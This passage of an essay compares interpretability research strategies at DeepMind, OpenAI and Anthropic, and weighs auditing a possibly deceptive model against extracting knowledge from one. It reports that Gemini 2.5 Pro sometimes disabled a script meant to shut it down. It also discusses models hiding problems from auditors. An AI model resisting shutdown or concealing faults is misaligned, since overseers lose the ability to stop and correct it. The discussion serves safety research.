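Researchers disagree about whether to pursue complete understanding. Google DeepMind's team gave it up as its main goal partly because the errors of sparse autoencoders show no sign of going away and because networks compensate for deleted parts. The team now chooses tasks with measurable results and tries the simplest method first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals. In his introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview, Robert Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

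Leo Gao of OpenAI defends that vision in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, and he likens full understanding to using a proper debugger. He also expects full understanding to carry over better to future models that differ from today's. He illustrates recent progress with a well-known circuit from 2022, which contained more than two dozen attention heads with over 1,500 channels in all. In his team's weight-sparse models, about six channels and neurons account for behaviour of roughly similar complexity, although the team trained those models to be simple. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that he and his colleagues can devise.

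One reply to Gao's essay argues that full understanding is out of reach even for a single question. To be certain of an answer, a person would have to show that no hidden structure in the model overturns it, and a model contains too much detail about the world for one person to do that. Safety auditors face the same problem of proving an absence, as does anyone who wants to be certain why a model made a prediction.

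Amodei's aims lie between the two. He wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet strongly that within five to ten years it would work like a brain scan for AI. Detecting most problems is much easier than detecting all of them, and a tool with 70% coverage might manage it. Published results are still some way short. The best tool in AuditBench found 58% of planted behaviours and was not an interpretability tool, though Anthropic may have better unpublished methods.

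DeepMind's approach suits the modest version of microscope AI, because researchers can measure how much of the network's advantage an extracted rule keeps, and the team recommends measurable tasks of this kind. But it will leave fewer researchers working on the complete understanding that the strong version needs. Gao's programme would supply that understanding, though slowly. His next milestone is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, which would teach researchers a great deal about networks but almost nothing new about the world. Anthropic could meet Amodei's target with tools that recognise known kinds of fault but never discover a new concept, so meeting it would be weak evidence that microscope AI is close.

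### Which task is harder

If one correct finding is enough for either task, extraction is harder than auditing. An auditor knows roughly what to look for, can use simple methods built from examples, and can act on a warning without a full explanation. A laboratory extracting knowledge from a model has to find something unfamiliar, work out how its parts connect, and teach it to a person.

Certifying that a capable and possibly deceptive model has no important problems is harder than any extraction whose results people can check by experiment. A laboratory extracting rules about castings can stop after finding three good ones, test them on real castings, and leave the rest in the network. An auditor has to look for every important problem, cannot prove by experiment that none remain, and may face a model that hides things.

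Extraction loses its advantage over auditing when people cannot test what they learn. Someone who builds a power station relying on a general model's forecast of how an alloy will age needs to know every consideration that would change the forecast. If the model might be deceptive, they would also have to show that nothing in it had distorted the reasoning. They would need the same guarantee as an auditor for every part of the model that affects the forecast, and they would still have to understand the forecast themselves.
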